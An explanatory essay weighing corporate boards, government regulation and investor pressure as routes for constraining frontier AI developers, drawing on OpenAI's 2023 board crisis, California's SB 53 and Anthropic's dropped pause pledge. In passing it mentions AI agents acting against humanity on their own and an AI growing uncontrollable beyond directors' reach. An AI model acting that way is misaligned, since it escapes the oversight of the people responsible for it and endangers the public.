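# Where AI safety advocacy should focus: company boards, government regulation or investor pressure

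## By what routes can outsiders constrain an AI company?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations outside company management who try to constrain AI development because they think it is dangerous. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Advocates can try to change who sits on these companies' boards, what the law requires, or what shareholders demand. They have argued over where to focus since November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

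One argument for constraining AI companies is that a company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while other people suffer most of the damage. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, list harms that range from bad health advice and mass disinformation to weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that act against humanity on their own. Others think constraint does more harm than good, because it delays any benefits AI would bring to medicine, science and productivity, and because a careful company that slows down may only lose its place to a careless one. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, both law professors, take these worries seriously but still favor caution, because reaching the benefits more slowly may be worth accepting for a lower risk of extinction.

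### How a company is governed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them with or without cause. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive under the company's bylaws. Shareholders have no right to run the business, according to Open Casebook, a law teaching text. Even someone who held nine-tenths of the shares could delay a product only by electing directors willing to order the delay.

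Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty of loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Judges generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, so an ordinary board that holds back a risky model can usually defend the decision as sound business, but little obliges it to hold the model back. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that the norm in Delaware favours financial returns when safety and profit conflict.

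Companies can alter this pattern in several ways, and the frontier developers have used all of those below.

A nonprofit parent is a charity that appoints the directors of a profit-making company. It can control the company without owning most of it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit owns 26% of the business yet can appoint and remove all of its directors. The charity's own directors must serve its mission and have no shareholders above them. They usually choose their own successors too, which protects them from investors but also from anyone who might correct them if they turned out to be incompetent or self-dealing.

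In a public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions make this duty weaker than it sounds. Directors owe no duty to members of the public who would benefit from the purpose, and they meet the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can sue to enforce the requirement, although in a listed company $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

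The first court ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a company short of capital whose directors agreed to a financing that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for its shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests even when selling control, and he dismissed the claims. A board therefore has good legal protection whether it gives priority to safety or to money.

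The other two devices work through votes. A company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board this way. Supervoting shares give their holders more votes than their share of ownership. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a majority of the seven agree, they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

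### What each route can compel

The board is the most direct route because directors can dismiss executives, block a release or cut off a project's budget without anyone else's permission. Advocates have no board seats, so they try to influence who gets appointed, what duties directors have and what information reaches them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise the possibility of going further by letting AI safety organisations or the government choose a few directors.

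In principle, governments can compel more than any other outsider. A legislature can ban a practice or require a licence to do business, and a regulator can then inspect and fine. Courts settle disputes and can order a company to stop. Governments have enacted milder measures than these powers allow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, have a separate power because they supervise charities. California's attorney general used it when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and in the resulting *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the company accepted conditions on who controls it and how it decides on safety. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*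 (2025), Delaware's attorney general also obtained advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance.

Investors have more tools but less power. They can vote, talk privately with management, sue, sell their shares or refuse to put in new money. Most shareholder proposals, the requests investors vote on at annual meetings, do not bind the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its meetings, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. Selling shares puts less pressure on a company than it might seem, because another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. Refusing new money can hurt far more, because frontier developers need enormous sums for computing. The Delaware financing shows how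 much control a company may give up when it runs short.

Employees are a fourth source of pressure, and they can influence boards, governments and investors. They can resist a board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they revolted against Altman's dismissal. They can take evidence to a government. They also affect what investors own. Microsoft hired Altman during that dispute to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think many of the top researchers would have followed him. Staff pressure can help or hinder efforts to control a company, and in 2023 it worked against the directors who were trying to exercise control.

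### Safety frameworks and who enforces them

Much of the argument over particular models is about the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm and needs safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

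Where no law applies, the company enforces its own safety framework, and the executive who wants to launch a model may also decide whether it is ready. The board can overrule that executive. Outsiders can publicise a breach in the hope of embarrassing the company.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. But the company writes the framework itself and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

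A company can also keep its legally required rules separate from its voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further than the law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document a watered-down version of the older one and notes that it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical capability in certain fields. If only the newer document counts under SB 53, no one can legally enforce that promise.

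### Five tests, and a launch one week away

Five tests help compare the routes: legal authority to stop an action, access to information, independence from profit, reach across competing companies, and ability to withstand opposition. A hypothetical case shows how a route can pass some of these tests and fail others.

A large frontier developer in California, incorporated in Delaware, plans to release a model next Tuesday. Today its safety team finds that the model gives novices expert-level help towards making a biological weapon, and that the planned safeguards don't prevent it. The company's framework forbids releasing the model in this state. But customers are waiting and a rival is close behind, so the chief executive decides to launch on time and fix the safeguards afterwards.

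The board has far more legal authority over a launch than regulators or shareholders do. Its members can meet the same day and, by majority vote, postpone the launch or dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, and the agreement with the California Attorney General allows it to do so even when a model has passed the company's own thresholds. SB 53 contains no power to block a release. The attorney general can sue only after a company has broken its framework, and the $1 million penalty is small for the companies it applies to, which all have annual revenue above $500 million. Shareholders can vote in new directors, but in a listed company with scattered owners that takes much longer than a week.

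Directors cannot act on a failed test if they never hear about it, and they depend heavily on what managers tell them. OpenAI's agreement partly addresses this problem by allowing the committee's chair to attend every meeting of the company's board and giving the chair the same safety information the board receives. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The state would probably learn even less. A failed test is not a "critical safety incident" under the California Legislature's definition, so the company need not report it as one, and it can wait until launch day to publish the required risk summary. Investors would see that summary at the same time as the public.

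The remaining route is through the safety team. SB 53 protects employees who assess such risks when they warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it guarantees them an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company. Those reports only have to reach the directors once a quarter, so a phone call would be faster in this case.

The people who could constrain a company vary in their independence from profit, even within a single route. Directors of an ordinary company work for its shareholders, and directors of a public benefit corporation may own its stock without that alone counting as a conflict of interest. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But most of them sit on the boards of both the charity and the company, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their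 position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Officials do not share in the revenue, but they have economic interests of their own. The California agreement cites the thousands of jobs and the more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state. Investors are the least independent. They would have a financial interest in delaying the launch only if they believed it threatened their returns, through lawsuits or a public disaster. Employees who hold shares face a milder form of the same conflict.

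A board controls only its own company. If it postpones a launch because of a flaw and a rival releases a model with the same flaw two weeks later, the public has gained only those two weeks. This is why McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that good governance at one developer can do much while its competitors race ahead. A statute binds every company that meets its definitions, at least until development moves outside its jurisdiction. A fund with stakes in several developers can make the same request of each, but it can seldom compel any of them to agree.

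The last test is whether a decision holds once powerful people try to reverse it. Founders with a majority of the votes can immediately defeat investors who want a delay. Federal law or policy can preempt, or displace, state rules on the same subject, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Boards face more practical than legal danger. The July 2026 ruling would give directors who delayed the launch a strong defence against a shareholder suit, but it would not stop the chief executive from resigning and taking the engineers along, or investors from withholding the next round of money. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but four days later he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave.

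## How did OpenAI's board lose control in November 2023?

The directors who dismissed Altman did not answer to any investor. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a charity in 2015, mostly with Musk's money. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people in any subject, benefits all of humanity. By 2019, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than donations would supply, so they set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but their returns were limited, to 100 times the original investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity.

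The charity controlled this business through a wholly owned company. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that this company was the general partner, or manager, of the partnership in which investors and employees held stakes. The company also managed a second business underneath, of which Microsoft owned 49%. All investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if that cost them their entire stake. The terms for the second business advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

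As directors of a charity, OpenAI's board members had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time notes. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Microsoft had no seat, although it had agreed to invest about $13 billion. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) reports that much of that came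 as credits for Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI therefore relied on one company for much of its money and computing.

### Five days in November

Many details of Altman's dismissal came out only in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the board's request, he put his evidence into a 52-page document. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

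On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman in a video call. Brockman, the board's chair, was not on the call (MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). A majority of the six-member board was four, so if Altman and Brockman had opposed the dismissal, all four other directors would have had to vote for it.

The board said in its public statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The directors gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They expected Brockman to stay on as an executive, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions three further departures, including that of the director of research.

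Microsoft and the other large investors had no say in the decision and were surprised by it. Over the weekend the company told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communications", not wrongdoing, finances or safety. Murati wanted Altman back and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. On 19 November Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, replaced her as interim chief executive. He also pressed the directors, threatening to resign unless they gave him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

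The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. The proposal therefore fitted OpenAI's mission, but it was unlikely to reassure shareholders. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it, and no merger followed.

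By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to work on AI. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. Fortune (2023) initially counted more than 500 signatures, and the Sun Journal later reported more than 700, out of roughly 770 employees. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that the staff complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Sutskever, who had written 52 pages of such evidence, also signed the letter.

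The directors resisted at first. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) describes them as ready to test whether employees would quit, while venture capital investors explored legal ways to force a reversal. But on 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

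In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. Altman added that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers. He regained his board seat in March 2024.

### Why legal authority was not enough

OpenAI's board lost control because the people who made the company valuable could leave it, not because a court overruled the directors or shareholders voted them out. The 2019 agreements allowed the board to sacrifice employees' and investors' money for the mission, but they did not oblige engineers to stay or investors to put in more.

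Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. According to Reuters, Microsoft proposed to absorb Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary, and Altman later thanked its executives for having been ready to welcome everyone. An engineer who resigns alone in protest loses a salary and does the company little harm, but more than 700 people could now move together to a rich employer that already ran the computers they used. Each of them risked much less, and OpenAI might not have survived their departure.

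Staff also had money at stake. In September 2023 the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares that would value it at up to $90 billion. A collapse in November would have destroyed much of what employees could hope to get for their shares. Aprill and colleagues, who cite that report, suspect that the protest letter would have meant more if its signers had no interest in selling their shares. It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Employees had also heard a serious accusation against their chief executive with nothing to support it, and many may have signed out of loyalty to him or fear for their work. But the directors had nothing of comparable value to offer anyone who took their side.

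How hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return is still in dispute. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding it. He testified that he had wanted clarity from the board and a stable OpenAI, and had made plans to hire its staff if necessary. One of Musk's lawyers called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement and in the choice of new directors. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Nadella did not need to demand Altman's return, because once Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, the directors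 could see that the staff might leave if the board held out.

The directors could in theory have accepted the company's destruction. Lostri and colleagues note that the board had admitted this might be "consistent with the mission". That could make sense if dangerous research ended with the company, but in November 2023 the researchers would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, outside the control of the charity's board. Lostri and colleagues argue that Altman would have been free there, and even encouraged, to release models as fast as possible.

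### What were the directors trying to do?

The lesson depends partly on why the directors removed their chief executive. If they lost control while trying to stop a dangerous technology, safety-minded boards look very weak. If they lost it because they no longer trusted him and handled his removal badly, the implications are narrower.

In the first days after the board fired Altman, many commentators assumed that safety was the reason. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, according to Fortune, that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce harm to the public. Lostri and colleagues added that several researchers had written to the board about Q*, an algorithmic advance they thought could bring artificial general intelligence much closer. Toner had also co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic and described how the release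 of ChatGPT had led rivals to speed up or get around their own safety reviews.

This evidence was thin. Lostri and colleagues acknowledged that details were sketchy, and they wondered how the board could have been unaware of a breakthrough when the chief scientist was a member. Toner wrote on 29 November 2023 that the board's decision was about its ability to supervise the company and was not motivated by a desire to slow OpenAI's work.

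The new board then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November had accurately given their reasons, which supports the claim that Altman's candour was the issue.

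OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had reason to want the dispute closed. Still, their summary of the motive matches what Toner wrote months earlier, and she had no reason to protect Altman.

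Toner and McCauley were much harsher about his behaviour than the summary was. In a joint statement quoted in *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Techlife News, 2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

Testimony at the 2026 trial showed more fully what they meant. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. She had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of any communication before ChatGPT's release, as Khaleej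 Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he had sometimes deceived her. Sutskever thought such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence.

Altman told the court that he was not trying to deceive the board and that there had been "misunderstandings". He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

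Most of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Musk was asking the court to remove Altman, Altman was defending his job, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded their own AI companies. Sutskever's evidence against Altman is harder to dismiss, though, because he also held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, and testimony that hurt the company could have cost him a great deal.

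The accounts conflict less than they appear to. Directors depend on managers for information, so a dispute about candour can matter for safety even when nobody is arguing about a particular risk. OpenAI's directors, for instance, could not have delayed ChatGPT if they did not know it was coming. But the directors do not try to stop a particular piece of work in any of these accounts except the unconfirmed story about Q*. In November 2023 they tried to remove a popular chief executive, which is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. Staff would have had less reason to walk out over a postponed launch.

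### Bad decisions or a bad structure?

The directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale's lawyers found that the board had rushed it, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems in management and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Governance experts told MacLellan that announcing it on a Friday afternoon had left staff without time to absorb the news, and that a larger board with more varied experience would have known better how to deal with partners and employees. The board had shrunk from eight members in 2019 to six. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an experienced investor, was among those who had left.

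The board had also failed to secure allies. The interim chief executive it chose wanted Altman to keep his job, and her successor demanded proof within days. The board had Sutskever's evidence, but staff complained that they saw none of it. A better-prepared board might have briefed Microsoft in confidence, included a few documented examples in its announcement and found an interim chief executive who supported firing Altman. Employees would then have found it harder to treat the accusation as baseless.

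Murati's and Sutskever's behaviour suggests that explaining the board's decision might not have been enough. Murati had experienced Altman's conduct at first hand, yet she wanted him to stay and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also thought the board had not followed a process she could trust, so more careful directors might have kept her support. But the board's process cannot explain why Sutskever changed sides. He knew the case against Altman better than anyone, and he testified that he signed the letter to save the company from destruction. If he put OpenAI's survival ahead of his own evidence, many of his colleagues might have done the same after reading it.

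Any board would have faced this part of the problem because it came from OpenAI's structure. OpenAI had attracted staff with shares that became very valuable and had taken most of its funding from a company that could also hire those staff. Both the staff and the funder had reason to resist a decision that threatened OpenAI's value, however carefully the directors reached it. Aprill and colleagues conclude that Altman had gathered so much power inside OpenAI and in Silicon Valley that he, rather than the board, was in charge.

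*Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by three specialists in corporate governance, compares the employee revolt to unionisation without a union and warns that it could embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular boards. It adds that a board almost always loses credibility when it reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure.

By 2023, some of the employees most likely to side with the directors had already left OpenAI. Lostri and colleagues write that a group led by Dario Amodei, then the company's vice president of research, had quit a few years earlier to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was no longer cautious enough. The directors turned to Anthropic after they dismissed Altman, but by then it was a competitor.

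## Does that loss show that advocates should turn to government?

Eleven days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Lostri and colleagues wrote that a society that wants to slow AI down will have to do it through government regulation. They called the idea of meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". Over the next year and a half other lawyers reached similar conclusions, and so did two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him. Put together, their argument runs like this:

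1. Frontier AI needs vast amounts of capital.
2. The people who supply a company's money and labour can take them elsewhere.
3. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
4. So no board can hold a company back for long.
5. Only law binds all the companies at once.

If all five statements are true, advocates should spend their effort on legislators and regulators, and little of it on boards.

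### Who made the argument

Lostri and colleagues compared AI with cybersecurity. For decades, they write, American law shielded technology companies from responsibility for insecure products, and the government promoted voluntary standards. Companies neglected careful design because it slowed products down and didn't increase profits. The Biden administration eventually called for software makers to be more accountable. Lostri and colleagues take no position on what AI rules should contain, or even on whether regulation is the best policy overall, and claim only that society can't trust the industry to decide.

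In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) put more weight on the market for talent. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarises his point as being that Microsoft's plan to hire Altman was close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita thought that even a ban on pursuing profit with no loopholes would fail, because investors would prefer companies that left the possibility open. According to Board Agenda, he also doubted that directors could "pull the plug" on an AI that had become uncontrollable. He recommended legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

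The two former directors published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* in The Economist in May 2024 (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could be a model for others, but concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI.

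Taylor and Summers replied for the new board a few days later. Kachwala (2024) reports in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that they disputed the account of Altman's dismissal and said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation. This was an easy concession, because it did not commit OpenAI to any particular bill. Caputo (2024) notes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI and others argued for self-regulation, or for waiting for Congress, when California considered an AI safety bill later that year.

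*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers a theory of why OpenAI's structure failed. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. A bidder offers shareholders a high price, planning to raise profits by dropping those commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who care about the commitments may sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore drop the commitments themselves.

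OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by weakening their shareholders. According to the Harvard chapter, they were guarding against the wrong people, because their engineers and cloud suppliers also held large stakes in future profits and neither company could operate without them. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor who dislikes a board's decision can complain or sell, but OpenAI's engineers and Microsoft could stop the company from operating.

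### Can a company escape its dependence on money and staff?

OpenAI's history supports the claim about capital. By late 2024 it was raising $6.5 billion while planning to give up the structure that had let its board dismiss Altman. The need for money also explains why staff became so interested in profit. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to match what scarce engineers could earn elsewhere, and banks are reluctant to lend to businesses with uncertain prospects, so start-ups pay partly in shares. Shares give employees more reason to accept risk, because a success could make them rich, whereas employees on a salary alone mostly want the company to survive.

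In February 2024, OpenAI employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis in November 2023, outside investors had been pulling out of such sales and considering whether to value the company's shares at zero.

The Harvard chapter discusses other ways to pay staff. A company could give them more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great influence over pay, and some dangers might appear only long after the shares had been handed out. The company could also raise cash for salaries by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept its social promises, but few investors would want to buy them. These schemes might weaken the pressure on a board, but neither would remove a frontier developer's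 need for outside money.

Staff and investors can threaten to leave only if they have somewhere better to go. Tallarita worried that talent could be "acquired and redeployed free from these constraints". If Microsoft had been under the same constraints as OpenAI, engineers could still have moved there to stay with Altman or protect their income, but their work would still have been supervised.

Safety researchers can leave too, but they seem to have less power when they do. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the old board was replaced, and that the company largely dismantled their teams. OpenAI kept developing products without them, which it could hardly have done without the 700 people who threatened to leave in November 2023.

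### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Some of the best evidence on competition comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a certain way. Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the required safeguards, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

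Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its board and chief executive, Dario Amodei, approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for the most capable systems. For example, once AI can fully automate the work of top research teams, the industry-wide recommendations include a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not cause catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic's own plan at that stage includes ambitious security research, but the company does not guarantee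 that it will meet that standard.

The company's reasoning is close to the third premise. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

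This is significant support for the argument, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its lack of caution. But by the new policy's own account, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected that a pause would make it fall behind, not because one had. It also had a commercial interest in a looser rule, so outsiders have reason to be somewhat suspicious of its forecast.

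Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic also cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

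The old promise may have been weaker than its reputation suggested. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed for this if other developers did not make similar commitments. Commenters on the post at the forum LessWrong disagreed over whether such promises had ever meant pausing even if others did not. The policy was certainly easy to change, as Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

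Even so, the policy affected what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including filters that block dangerous content, and it says the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy. A board may therefore be able to maintain some restraint despite competition, but it will find it much harder to defend a safeguard that means giving up the lead.

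### Does law bind everyone?

*Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) compares competition without enforced rules to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players end up committing fouls to survive. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline among the harmful products that companies have sold for profit. Shareholders often kept their gains from these products while society paid for the damage.

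But a national law binds only the companies within its reach. Strine expects dangerous AI to be dangerous everywhere, no matter where its developer is legally based, and thinks the United States, the European Union and other wealthy countries may have to act together. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors. A government that wants AI for its military has less reason to restrain the companies that build it.

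Companies could also agree to restrain themselves. In its new policy, Anthropic makes some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could enforce voluntary rules for a time. Such an agreement would ease the fear of falling behind, but any company could still refuse to join. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation.

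### Objections to giving up on boards

One objection is that a single mishandled dismissal proves little. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Khosla blamed that particular board rather than boards in general. He was OpenAI's first venture investor and had money at stake, but the objection does not depend on him. The old directors acted hastily and were not trying to stop a product. Toner later said that the four who dismissed Altman "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", according to Fortune (2024). Their defeat is weaker evidence of how a well-prepared board would fare if it postponed one release.

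There are few other cases to learn from. Fried and Reiter, two Harvard scholars, call self-appointed people who may override investors for the sake of a company's mission "mission guardians". In a 2026 abstract published by LexBlog, they write that only one company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, had tried such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

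Charitable foundations that own businesses have a more encouraging record. They are common in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these businesses generally perform as well financially as comparable companies, often with less risk. There is less evidence on social performance, but it is also favourable. These results may not carry over to AI, because a foundation that owns most of an established business has less need to please outside investors than a charity whose company must keep raising billions.

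Another objection is that regulators may know too little about AI. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the gap in expertise between officials and companies may be wider in AI than in other fields, and that companies may capture their regulators, who would then serve the industry. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect effective regulation to be unusually hard, even compared with regulating earlier new technologies. They mention that during a decade in which solar power grew by roughly 25% a year, forecasters repeatedly predicted that it would level off. *Welcome to the Machine*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns that tight regulation entangles government with business, and that dominant companies can profit from alarm about AI.

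Toner and McCauley foresaw the danger of regulatory capture. The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation* reports that they wanted policymakers to act independently of the leading companies and avoid burdening small ones. They also suggested transparency requirements and incident tracking, which would give officials some of the information they lack. Company boards can lack information too, as OpenAI's old board did about the release of ChatGPT.

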